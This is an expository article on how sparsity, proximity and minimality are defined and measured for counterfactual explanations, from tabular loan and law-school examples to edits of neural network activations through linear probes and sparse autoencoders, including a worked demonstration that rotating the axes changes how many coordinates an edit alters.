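# Sparsity and Minimality Criteria for Counterfactual Edits to Neural Network Activations

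## Counterfactuals, activations and the ways of measuring a change

A counterfactual explanation of a model's decision describes a change to the input that would have produced a different decision. The idea developed around automated decisions about people, such as loans and hiring. Of all the changes that would have worked, the explanation should give one that alters few parts of the input, and those only slightly. More recently, researchers have begun to make the same sort of edit to a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. They look for the smallest edit that changes the answer, but "smallest" is harder to define for activations because nobody has labelled them.

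### What a counterfactual has to do

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. In their general definition, a counterfactual explanation states the score the model would have returned if some variables had different values and all the others stayed the same. Ideally the new values differ as little as possible from the old ones, so that the explanation describes the "closest possible world" with a different outcome. They left open how to measure closeness, which philosophers have debated for decades. They also thought that several different counterfactuals would often help an applicant more than the single closest one.

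Later authors split this definition into separate conditions. The paper accompanying the R package *counterfactuals* (2023) lists three that matter here. Validity means the changed input gets the desired prediction. Proximity means the changed input is close to the original. Sparsity means it differs from the original in only a few variables. These conditions can conflict, since an input very close to the original will tend to get a similar prediction, so the package's definition requires a counterfactual to meet "at least some" of its conditions.

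Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, work through the case of Alice, whom a bank has refused a mortgage on the strength of her income, credit score, education and age. A rise of $10,000 in her income would get her the loan. So would a rise of $50,000, which is just as valid but further away. They write the search for the nearest valid input as

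$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y',$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the changed one, $f$ the model, $y'$ the answer Alice wants and $d$ some measure of distance. Sparsity enters as an extra penalty on the difference $x' - x$. It needs its own term because the number of variables changed and the total amount of change can trade off. Alice might qualify through a large rise in income alone, or through a modest rise together with a slightly better credit score.

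The usual argument for sparsity is that people can process only a few pieces of information at once. In *NICE*, which presents an algorithm for finding counterfactuals in tabular data, Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021) cite findings that the limit is five to nine pieces, but also studies in which users preferred more complex explanations. They call sparsity a very rough measure. A $200 raise and a $10,000 raise each change one variable, so the two explanations are equally good by this measure, even though a loan applicant would find the smaller raise easier to get.

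Changing "few" variables can mean more than one thing. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes one method that returns minimal sets of variables, meaning sets from which nothing can be left out, and another that returns sets of the smallest possible size. A set of three variables can be minimal in the first sense even when a different variable would be enough on its own.

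### L0, L1 and L2

Write the change as a list of numbers $\delta = x' - x$, with one entry per variable. Three measures of its size will recur:

$$\text{L0} = \text{number of entries with } \delta_i \neq 0, \qquad \text{L1} = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \text{L2} = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

L0 counts the changes. L1 adds up their absolute sizes. L2 is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) length. Take two changes to an input with three variables:

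| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |

Suppose one change alters a single activation by 3 and another alters three activations by 1 each. The first change is smaller under L0. The second is smaller under L2, because squaring makes an entry of 3 contribute nine times as much as an entry of 1. The two are equal under L1.

The choice of measure matters most when an algorithm minimises it. Suppose that a model will change its answer once $2\delta_1 + \delta_2$ reaches 4. The smallest change by L2 is (1.6, 0.8), which alters both variables. The smallest by L1 is (2, 0), which alters only the variable that has more effect per unit. Minimising L1 therefore often produces sparse changes, even though L1 doesn't count altered entries. L0 scores (2, 0) and (0, 4) alike because each alters one entry, the same problem as with the two raises.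 *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes L1 as a bridge between proximity and sparsity and reports that the choice of distance has a significant effect on results.

L1 and L2 also depend on units. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars changes both but leaves L0 the same, and a raw sum counts a change of one dollar the same as a change of one year of age. Brughmans and colleagues therefore divide each numerical difference by the range of that variable before summing. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark, separately reports the share of attempts that reach the target prediction, the Euclidean distance for continuous variables, and the fraction of variables modified. It also scores plausibility, meaning how well the changed input fits the distribution of the data. A counterfactual can be valid and sparse but still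 implausible, as in an example from Brughmans and colleagues that would require an applicant to wait until the age of 140.

### What there is to edit inside a network

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector a network holds at one layer for one input or token is called an activation. Such an activation has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and thousands in larger models.

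The running vector that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, writes the work of layer $\ell$ in two steps:

$$h^{(\ell+1/2)} = h^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell)}), \qquad h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell+1/2)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell+1/2)}).$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part (MLP) then processes each token on its own. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so an edit to the residual stream at one layer carries through to the input of every later layer.

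A coordinate is one entry of an activation, and its value depends on the basis, the set of axes used to describe the vector. Similarly, a house's position can be given by its distance north and east of the town hall or by its distance along and across the street grid, and the numbers differ even though the house is in the same place. Some coordinates in a network are more natural to study individually than others. A neuron is a coordinate that passes through its own nonlinear function, such as the one in the middle of a transformer's feed-forward part that turns negative values into zero. The residual stream has no such step, so in theory its individual coordinates should have no special significance, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that in practice they do.

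Neurons are not labeled with concepts, meaning properties that people can name, and a single neuron can respond to more than one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Researchers who want to edit a concept have therefore looked for something other than single neurons to change.

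### Linear probes

The simplest is a linear probe, a small model that a researcher trains to predict from an activation whether some concept is present. It computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and compares the result with a threshold:

$$s = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_m h_m + b, \qquad \text{concept present if } s > 0.$$

The probe direction is the weight vector $w$, which has the same number of coordinates as the activation. For example, if the activation is $h = (2, 1, 0.5)$, the weights are $w = (0.5, -1, 2)$ and $b = -0.5$, then the sum $w \cdot h + b$ is $1 - 1 + 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and the probe classifies the concept as present. Lowering the third coordinate of $h$ from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the sum to −0.1, so the probe classifies the concept as absent.

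That is already a counterfactual, with a change of (0, 0, −0.3), but validity is now ambiguous. The edit succeeded as measured by the probe. Whether it also changes the network's output is a separate test, and an edit can pass either test without passing the other.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a concept chosen in advance and examples labelled for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. It learns a large set of directions from unlabelled activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a code $z$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the activation:

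$$z = \text{Enc}(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = \text{Dec}(z) = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that leaves most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation value of one latent, and $d_i$, a column of the decoder matrix, is the direction that latent contributes. The term "latent" follows *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, which uses it to distinguish the learned units from the concepts the model is supposed to contain, since the two may not match. There are usually many more latents than coordinates. For example, Mendoza-Smith's main setting for Pythia-70M has 4,096 latents for 512 coordinates.

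Training balances two aims, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out as a reconstruction loss and a sparsity term. In the original form the sparsity term is the L1 size of the code:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

A larger $\lambda$ reduces the number of active latents but worsens the reconstruction. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and fix the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, with $k = 64$ in the Pythia example. Finding the best code with at most $k$ active latents is NP-hard, so the encoder computes a quick approximation.

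Here L0 and L1 instead measure how many latents it takes to describe an activation. For a counterfactual, we want to know how many latents change between two activations, and an SAE's training objective has no term for that.

### Editing through an SAE

The obvious way to use an SAE for editing is to encode the activation, change some latents to get a new code $z'$, and hand the network $\text{Dec}(z')$. But the decoder's output was only an approximation to begin with, so this swaps the whole activation for an approximate one and makes the intended change on top. The standard edit adds only the difference between the two reconstructions:

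$$h' = h + \text{Dec}(z') - \text{Dec}(z) = h + \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\, d_i.$$

The decoder's bias cancels, and so do the contributions of latents whose values did not change. The SAE's reconstruction error, $h - \text{Dec}(z)$, stays in the activation. If the code does not change, the edit returns $h$ exactly.

Suppose an SAE with zero bias describes the earlier activation (2, 1, 0.5) with a single active latent of value 2 and direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). The reconstruction is (1.6, 1.2, 0), so the error is (0.4, −0.2, 0.5). If we remove the latent by setting its value to zero, decoding the new code directly gives (0, 0, 0) and loses the error. The difference edit instead subtracts (1.6, 1.2, 0) from the original activation, so the error (0.4, −0.2, 0.5) is preserved.

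The part of an activation that an SAE misses can matter greatly even when it is small. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The unmodified model completed 68% of its simulated tasks. When the researchers replaced its layer 16 activation with the SAE's reconstruction, with no other edit, it completed none, although the reconstruction accounted for 99.9% of the variance in the activations. They attribute this to OpenVLA building each movement from seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins, so that a small error can make the model choose the wrong bin and the mistakes then compound. A second robot model, π0.5, outputs continuous movements and kept a success rate above 95% with the same replacement. For their edits,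 Jin and colleagues used the difference formula, multiplying chosen latents by a factor $\alpha$, which moves the activation by $(\alpha - 1)\sum z_i d_i$ over those latents.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, make the same edit in vision models, also because direct decoding introduces errors across all dimensions and obscures the effect of the one latent under study. These models hold one activation for each small patch of the image, so they also had to decide where to edit. They ranked the patches by how strongly the latent was active and edited the smallest set that held at least 80% of its total activation, with a minimum of four patches, so the edit is sparse in patches as well as in latents.

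### What should be counted?

In the small example above, the edit changed one latent and two coordinates, and its Euclidean length was 2. With a real SAE, the gap between the number of latents changed and the number of coordinates changed is far wider. An ordinary decoder direction can have nonzero entries in every coordinate, so switching off one latent in Pythia-70M may alter all 512. The expander SAEs that Mendoza-Smith proposes restrict each direction to a small, fixed number of coordinates. In the most compressed version for Qwen2.5-3B, switching off one latent alters at most seven.

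Changes to a loan table are easy to count. The bank chose income, credit score, education and age as the columns before anyone asked for a counterfactual, and an applicant who is told that one of them must change knows what that means. An activation is a list of a few hundred or a few thousand unnamed numbers. A sparse edit could change only a few coordinates, neurons, probe directions or latents, or it could apply in only a few places, and the same edit can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. It is unclear which of these units, if any, can serve the same purpose as the named columns.

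## Counting changes in exam scores and in images

The preference for few changes is easiest to defend when the columns of the data already have names. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a cut-down version of a law-school dataset common in fairness research, whose three columns give each student's race, grade-point average (GPA) before law school and score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). They trained a small neural network to predict each student's average first-year grade, on a scale where 0 is average. They then asked what would have to be different about each of five students for the network to predict exactly 0.

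Person 2 had a GPA of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48.0. The network predicted 0.54, which is above average, so Person 2's counterfactual describes a weaker candidate. Person 3 had a GPA of 3.3, an LSAT score of 28.0 and a prediction of −0.77. Person 2 is white, which the dataset codes as 0, and Person 3 is black, which it codes as 1.

### One question, three distances

Wachter and colleagues searched for the changed input $x'$ by solving

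$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The squared term measures how far the prediction is from the target, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term relative to the distance $d$. The procedure solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the prediction is close enough to the target. Because this kind of search can get stuck in a poor solution, the procedure starts from several random points and keeps the best result.

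They did this with three versions of $d$, and got very different answers:

| Distance | Person 2: GPA, LSAT, race | Person 3: GPA, LSAT, race |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | 3.3, 28.0, 1 |
| Plain L2 | −1.6, 45.9, 0 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
| Normalised L2 | 3.5, 33.1, 0 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 |
| Weighted L1 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |

In these runs, race had to be 0 or 1. When it could vary freely under plain L2, the search returned meaningless values for race: 0.9 for Person 2 and −0.3 for Person 3. The search was therefore run once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and the closer answer was kept.

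A GPA of −1.6 is impossible, but it belongs to the closer counterfactual under the paper's measure, squared L2 distance in raw units. That counterfactual changes GPA by 5.3 and LSAT by 2.1, for a squared distance of about 32.5. Keeping GPA fixed and lowering LSAT to 32.4 gives 243. GPA ranges over a few points and LSAT over dozens, so almost any change to GPA is small in raw units.

Normalised L2 corrects for this by dividing each squared difference by the standard deviation of its variable. (As printed, the formula doesn't square the standard deviation, so the result still depends partly on the units.) The GPAs are now believable, but the search still changes both of them slightly.

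The third distance is

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a student from the median: take everyone's distance from the median value, then take the median of those distances. A change of one point costs less in a variable that differs widely between students, and a few extreme students hardly affect the weights. The formula does need a patch for yes-or-no columns. If more than half the students share a value, the MAD is zero, and someone has to choose the weight another way.

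With weighted L1, GPA stayed exactly where it was for all five students. None of the L2 runs managed that for any of them.

### Why L1 leaves variables alone

The earlier example, where minimizing L1 gave the change (2, 0) and minimizing L2 gave (1.6, 0.8), shows the same effect. Under squared L2, changing a variable by 0.1 from zero adds only 0.01 to the penalty, so the total penalty is lower when every variable that affects the prediction changes a little. If the prediction moves by $g_k$ for each unit of variable $k$, the change that minimizes plain squared L2 makes every $\delta_k$ proportional to $g_k$, so an entry is zero only if its variable has no effect on the prediction.

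Weighted L1 applies the same penalty, $1/\text{MAD}_k$, to every unit of change in variable $k$. For a linear model with no limits on the variables, the total penalty is therefore smallest when only one variable changes, the one with the largest effect per unit of penalty, $|g_k| \times \text{MAD}_k$ (ties aside). A second variable can change if the model is nonlinear or if there is a limit on how far a variable may move.

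In *S-CFE*, Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues note that existing methods rely on L1 for sparsity. They propose a penalty that favours sparsity more strongly, the sum of $|\delta_k|^p$ with $p$ below 1. With $p = ½$, one change of 4 has a penalty of 2 and four changes of 1 have a total penalty of 4, whereas L1 gives 4 in both cases. As $p$ approaches 0, the sum approaches the L0 count. The paper reports sparser counterfactuals that still stay close to the original. The penalty with $p$ below 1 is not convex, so the optimisation is harder and a search can settle on a solution that is only locally best.

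Wachter and colleagues wanted sparsity because a counterfactual with few changes is easier to communicate and understand. Person 2, for example, would have had an average predicted grade with an LSAT score of 32.4. They used weighted L1 again on a network that predicts diabetes risk from eight variables, asking what would bring the risk score to 0.5. A different insulin level was enough for two of the three people they show, while the third also needed a different glucose level.

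The short sentence leaves things out, though. GPA dropped out of Person 2's answer because a smaller change to LSAT could reach the target, not because the network ignores GPA. The answer also doesn't mention race, although Person 3's does: "if your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'". Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part.

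### What "minimal" can mean

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* formally defines three meanings of "minimal", the first two of which have already come up. A change is *irreducible* if changing only some of its variables, to any values, would not have been enough. It has the *fewest* changes if no other change that works alters fewer variables. It is *shortest* if no valid counterfactual is closer to the original under a chosen distance.

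For example, a loan applicant could be approved by earning $20,000 more, or by both paying off $1,000 of debt and adding $1,000 to savings, where no amount of either would work alone. Both answers are irreducible. The first has the fewest changes, while the second is the shortest if distance is the sum of the dollar amounts. An answer with the fewest changes is always irreducible, but no other implication between these three criteria holds for every distance.

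Person 2 is a real example of a shortest counterfactual that is not irreducible. Normalised L2 lowered GPA from 3.7 to 3.5 and LSAT from 48.0 to 33.1. Under weighted L1, lowering LSAT alone was enough, though it had to fall slightly further, to 32.4. The L2 counterfactual included the GPA change only because it made the total distance shorter.

Counting can also leave a tie that a distance would break. The paper's running example is a classifier that picks an outing for a friend from the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. On a hot day, a friend who likes climbing goes to the beach. They would go to the mountain in mild weather and to the cinema in freezing weather. Both answers change only the temperature, so both are irreducible and have the fewest changes. If the chosen distance from "hot" to "mild" is smaller than from "hot" to "freezing", minimizing it would select only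 "mild".

Irreducible answers are easier to find. If no values of some set of variables will change the decision, no values of a smaller set will either, so a search can try to drop the variables one at a time. For a classifier written as a logical formula over $n$ yes-or-no variables, the paper reports that $n$ calls to a standard logic solver are enough. It gives no such bound for the fewest changes or the shortest distance. (All three problems are NP-hard, so even a single call may take very long.)

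None of these properties ensures that a change will work for anyone else. If it is freezing and the friend likes reading, they go to the cinema. Changing the activity they like to skiing sends them to the mountain instead. On a mild day, the same change doesn't affect where they go.

### Objections to the smallest change

The plainest complaint about L0 is that it ignores size, as with the raises of $200 and $10,000 that both count as one change. The usual reply is to keep the count but add a distance. Furman, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlowNet*, train a model that builds a counterfactual step by step, choosing a variable, then its new value, then whether to stop. It learns to produce each counterfactual with a probability proportional to a score, and the score multiplies separate terms for validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity. The terms for proximity and sparsity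 are

$$R_d = e^{-\lVert x' - x \rVert_p}, \qquad R_s = e^{-\max(\text{L0} - 1,\; 0)}.$$

Both raises get the full sparsity score of 1, but the smaller one gets a higher proximity score. If the two terms have equal weight, their product is $e^{-(\text{distance} + \text{L0} - 1)}$, so changing a second variable increases the product only when it shortens the distance by more than 1. Users can change this threshold by adjusting the weights.

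There may be no single right way to trade off sparsity, proximity and plausibility. The algorithm of Brughmans and colleagues finds the most similar training example that gets a different prediction and copies its values into the original, one variable at a time. Users can choose a version that favours sparsity, proximity or plausibility. Across 40 datasets, Brughmans and colleagues found that more plausible counterfactuals were less sparse or less close to the original.

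A more serious worry is that the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary. In the diabetes example, the target risk was 0.5 and the three counterfactuals scored 0.51. A small measurement error or retraining the network could reverse that result. The nearest crossing may also be a quirk of the model. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that image classifiers have many small local irregularities, and that a search for the nearest change of class tends to find one of these instead of a feature the classifier generally relies on.

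People don't seem to look for minimal changes either. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Delaney and colleagues (2023) in which people made up their own counterfactuals. These were not close to the decision boundary and looked more like typical members of the other class. Minimal changes often put the example in a sparsely populated region where it did not clearly belong to either class.

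This evidence counts against choosing the shortest change, but less clearly against choosing the fewest changes. L0 does not depend on how much each variable changes. That looked like a flaw in the example of the two raises, but it is useful here because a counterfactual can be sparse and still end up well inside the other class.

Sun and colleagues build on this with the Sparse Explanation Value, which counts how many of a person's values one must replace with typical ones, such as the population average, before the prediction changes. In their example, a model rates an applicant as a high credit risk. The applicant rents, wants a loan of more than $10,000 and finished high school, while the typical person has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree. No single replacement is enough to lower the risk rating, but replacing the loan amount and either housing or education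 is, so the value is 2. Starting instead from the typical person and copying in the applicant's values gives 1, since the large loan alone makes that person high-risk.

Because each replacement is a typical value, nothing makes the method stop at the boundary. But only the replaced variables become typical, so the resulting mix of new and original values could still be unusual or close to the boundary. Sun and colleagues also say that their measure suits tables "where each feature is meaningful", which excludes much of the data neural networks work with.

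### Images: few pixels or few attributes?

An image is also a table of numbers, but its columns are pixel values, which nobody would cite in an explanation. Turning blond hair brown alters thousands of pixels, but a viewer sees one change. Conversely, a faint pattern spread over the whole image, called an adversarial perturbation, can change a classifier's answer while a person sees no difference. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought that counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them as explanations.

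Bender, Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a face that a classifier scores as borderline between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest edit that would change the classification is a faint change to a combination of unrelated pixels. They prefer an edit that clearly changes the mouth and nothing else, even though it is larger. In their view, the list of attributes a person would say had changed should be sparse.

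Their method, SCE, still works partly on pixels. It follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, uses an image-generating model to keep the result realistic, and resets parts of the picture to their original pixels after each step. To score the result, however, they run the original and edited faces through a second network that rates 40 attributes, and take the difference in each rating. They then find the largest difference in absolute value, divide the average absolute value of the others by it, and subtract the result from 1 to get the sparsity score. On a classifier for blond hair, SCE scored 79.3 out of 100, compared with 72.2 to 75.8 for three earlier methods.

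These scores cover only the edits that changed the classifier's answer, so a method can score high even when most of its edits fail. On a synthetic dataset called Square, where each image shows a square on a plain background, an earlier method called ACE scored 99.5 for sparsity but changed the classifier's answer for only 3.4% of the images. SCE without its smoothing step scored a perfect 100 but changed the answer for only 2%.

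### The Hoyer measure

A later paper from the same group, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, scores sparsity with the Hoyer measure instead. For a difference $\Delta$ with $d$ entries it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \text{L1}/\text{L2}}{\sqrt{d} - 1}.$$

For $\Delta = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, L1 and L2 are both 1 and $\sqrt{d}$ is 2, so the score is $(2 - 1)/(2 - 1) = 1$, the highest possible. For $(½, ½, ½, ½)$, L1 is 2 and L2 is 1, so the score is $(2 - 2)/(2 - 1) = 0$, the lowest possible. These can be the same vector written in two sets of axes, one rotated relative to the other, so the score depends on the axes as well as on the change.

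Unlike L0, the Hoyer score allows for entries that are small but not zero. The difference $(1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ has an L0 of 4, the same as $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, but its Hoyer score is 0.72. Multiplying every entry by ten leaves L1/L2 unchanged, so the score doesn't depend on the overall size of the edit. Bender and colleagues deliberately left out distance scores because, they argue, an edit that spreads many small changes over an image would do well on them but tell the user nothing.

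The encoder that supplies the axes has only two dimensions. For Square, they are the brightness of the square and of the background. For CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, they are how blond and how male the person looks. For Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, they are the probability of a tumour and the strength of the staining. A high score therefore means the edit changed one of these two things much more than the other. In CelebA, the edit could also have changed the person's age or make-up without affecting the score.

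Besides sparsity, the paper reports what it calls Gain. The researchers first train a classifier on misleading data, in which nearly all the blond people are women, for instance. They then generate counterfactuals and pick out those that changed its answer without changing the true label. After retraining on these, they measure how much of the classifier's remaining error has gone. Here are the results for four of the methods, all on a scale where 100 is best:

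| Method | Square: sparsity / Gain | CelebA: sparsity / Gain | Camelyon17: sparsity / Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 78.6 / 69.1 | 47.4 / 16.0 | 47.6 / −3.9 |
| FastDiME | 87.7 / 66.3 | 35.3 / 13.1 | 38.4 / 15.3 |
| SCE | 84.0 / 90.6 | 29.5 / 23.4 | 16.3 / 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 75.5 / 77.0 | 61.1 / 35.5 | 31.5 / 35.0 |

DiDAE, the paper's own method, scores 61.1 on CelebA, which for a single edit corresponds to changing the second attribute about 18% as much as the first. SCE's score of 29.5 corresponds to about 38%. But the paper acknowledges that DiDAE has an advantage on CelebA because the encoder was trained on the same attribute labels from which DiDAE gets its directions, so the scoring axes align with its edits. That advantage doesn't apply to Camelyon17, where DiDAE was less sparse than DiME and FastDiME.

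Sparsity was a poor predictor of usefulness. On Square, the sparsest method had the lowest Gain of these four, and on Camelyon17, the sparsest method made the classifier slightly worse. Some of the gaps in Gain are uncertain because SCE had only one run on each of the two real datasets and DiDAE's result on Camelyon17 varied by about 10 points between runs.

SCE's scores for blond hair also show the risk of comparing sparsity scores across papers. SCE was the sparsest of four methods when the scoring network rated 40 attributes, but the least sparse of the four in this table when the encoder had two. The formula and the classifier also differed, so the encoder may not be the only cause.

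### Changing one direction at a time

DiDAE edits the activation of a large pretrained image model, such as CLIP, and a separate decoder turns the edited activation back into an image. It needs a dictionary of directions and a way to find each direction's coefficient. An edit sets a single coefficient to the highest or lowest value it reaches in a set of real images, and has the same form as the difference edit for a single SAE latent. The edit is therefore as sparse as possible in the dictionary, but DiDAE does not minimize its length, which is one way to answer the objection about the boundary. DiDAE also needs no search for each image. On Square, it produced about 48 counterfactuals per second, while SCE took nearly a minute for each one.

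Without a dictionary, an older method, the diffusion autoencoder, moves every image along the one direction that most directly changes the classifier's answer. If the classifier has learned to associate blond hair with women, that direction mixes hair colour, make-up and sex, so the edit changes all three at once. With the dictionary, DiDAE can change hair colour in one picture and sex in another, so a person can see which of the two the classifier responds to.

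But DiDAE had lower validity, changing the answers of both the CelebA classifier and an independently trained copy for 58.9% of the faces, against 96.5% for SCE. The authors explain that the classifier relies on hair colour and sex about equally. When an edit changes only one of them, the other still supports the old answer, so the result is close to chance. They also suspect that SCE's figure is inflated, because some of its edits add textures that happen to fool both classifiers.

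Much depends on where the directions come from. With labelled attributes, the researchers can fit one direction to each. Without labels, they tried singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. On Square, this recovered the brightness of the square and of the background, but the directions for position were rotated, each mixing horizontal and vertical, because the amount of variation determines the plane in which position lies but not the axes within it.

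With a public SAE of 6,144 latents and ordinary photographs, changing one latent often changed several things in the picture. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, editing a latent labelled "tracks" tended to rearrange the whole scene, sometimes removing the train. An edit that succeeded in the activation could also fail in the image. In a test with fireboats and lifeboats, a linear approximation of the classifier predicted that moving a latent labelled "hertfordshire" would change the answer for 309 images. After decoding the images, running the real classifier and checking that the intended latent had moved, the researchers could confirm only 4.

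### What the columns supply

Counting changes works in the law-school table because the reader already knows what "LSAT" means. With images, someone first has to name the attributes, and the result depends on whether they choose 40 or two.

The columns are also fixed. A bank could replace income and savings with their sum and difference without losing information, but a change to income alone would then count as two changes. Nobody does this, because income and savings are the quantities applicants have.

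Finally, a count treats each variable as if it could change while the others stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues admit that this is naive. Their diabetes data include age and number of pregnancies, which can hardly vary independently. They defend the assumption partly by noting that counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their records, and a clerk can mistype one number without affecting the rest. They also doubt that a bank or a hospital could build an accurate model of how all the variables influence one another, or explain it to the public.

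In a table, changing the GPA column changes all the information about GPA that the network receives directly. Bender and colleagues found that editing one direction in an image model does not reliably change all the information about a concept. They tried to stop a CelebA classifier from relying on a person's sex by removing that direction from the activations and retraining. This achieved a Gain of 22.6, compared with 70.6 for retraining on counterfactual images. They attribute the lower Gain to the image model spreading a concept over several redundant directions, so that much of it survives when one is removed.

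## How rotating the axes changes the number of edited coordinates

An activation can be written in many sets of axes, and the number of coordinates an edit changes depends on which set we use. This is true even in the simplest case, where the edit only has to satisfy one linear probe.

### The smallest edit for one probe

Suppose we want to raise a probe's score by $\rho$. Adding an edit $\delta$ to the activation changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, where $w$ is the probe direction, so the edit must satisfy $w \cdot \delta = \rho$. Many edits satisfy this equation, and we want the smallest one.

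For L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\rho| = |w \cdot \delta| \le \lVert w \rVert_2 \, \lVert \delta \rVert_2,$$

so no valid edit can be shorter than $|\rho| / \lVert w \rVert_2$. Only an edit parallel to $w$ gets down to that length, and the one with the right effect on the score is

$$\delta = \frac{\rho \, w}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}.$$

It changes every coordinate that has a nonzero weight, in proportion to the weight.

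For L1, the corresponding bound is

$$|\rho| \le \sum_i |w_i| \, |\delta_i| \le \max_i |w_i| \, \sum_i |\delta_i|,$$

so the total change is at least $|\rho| / \max_i |w_i|$. An edit reaches this bound by putting everything on the coordinate $j$ with the largest absolute weight, so that $\delta_j = \rho / w_j$ and all the other entries are zero. (If several weights tie for largest, the change can also be split among them.)

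If $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\rho = 1$, the L2 edit is $w$ itself, (0.6, 0.8), because $w$ has length 1. The L1 edit is (0, 1.25), because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

We can describe the same plane with new axes, the first along $w$, in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the second at right angles to it, in the direction (−0.8, 0.6). A vector's new coordinates are its dot products with these two directions, so (0, 1.25) has new coordinates 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 and 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75.

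| Edit | Original axes | L0, L1, L2 | Axes aligned with $w$ | L0, L1, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 edit | (0.6, 0.8) | 2, 1.4, 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 1, 1 |
| L1 edit | (0, 1.25) | 1, 1.25, 1.25 | (1, 0.75) | 2, 1.75, 1.25 |

The activation, the probe and the two edits are the same as before, but the edit that changed one coordinate now changes two, and the other has gone from two to one. Only the L2 lengths stay put. (The Hoyer score depends on the axes for the same reason.)

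The choice of axes also affects which edit an algorithm finds. In the new axes the probe's weights are (1, 0), so minimising L1 gives (1, 0), which is the L2 edit. Minimising L1 in the original axes pushes the activation in a different direction.

### Any edit can be a one-coordinate edit

For any nonzero edit $\delta$ to an activation with $m$ coordinates, we can choose perpendicular axes so that the edit changes exactly one coordinate. Take $u_1 = \delta / \lVert \delta \rVert_2$ as the first axis, then use the Gram–Schmidt procedure to add axes $u_2, \dots, u_m$, each of length 1 and perpendicular to all the others. In this basis, coordinate $i$ of the edit is $u_i \cdot \delta$. The first coordinate is $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$, and the rest are zero because the other axes are perpendicular to $\delta$.

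Rotating the axes can make L0, the number of coordinates an edit $\delta$ changes, any value from 1 to $m$. A vector with $k$ entries equal to $\lVert \delta \rVert_2 / \sqrt{k}$ and zeros elsewhere has the same length as $\delta$, so some rotation of the axes gives the edit exactly those coordinates. In a random basis, the edit changes all $m$ coordinates with probability 1. L1 also depends on the basis. With 512 coordinates, its smallest value is the edit's length, its largest is 22.6 times that length, and in a typical random basis it is about 18 times that length.

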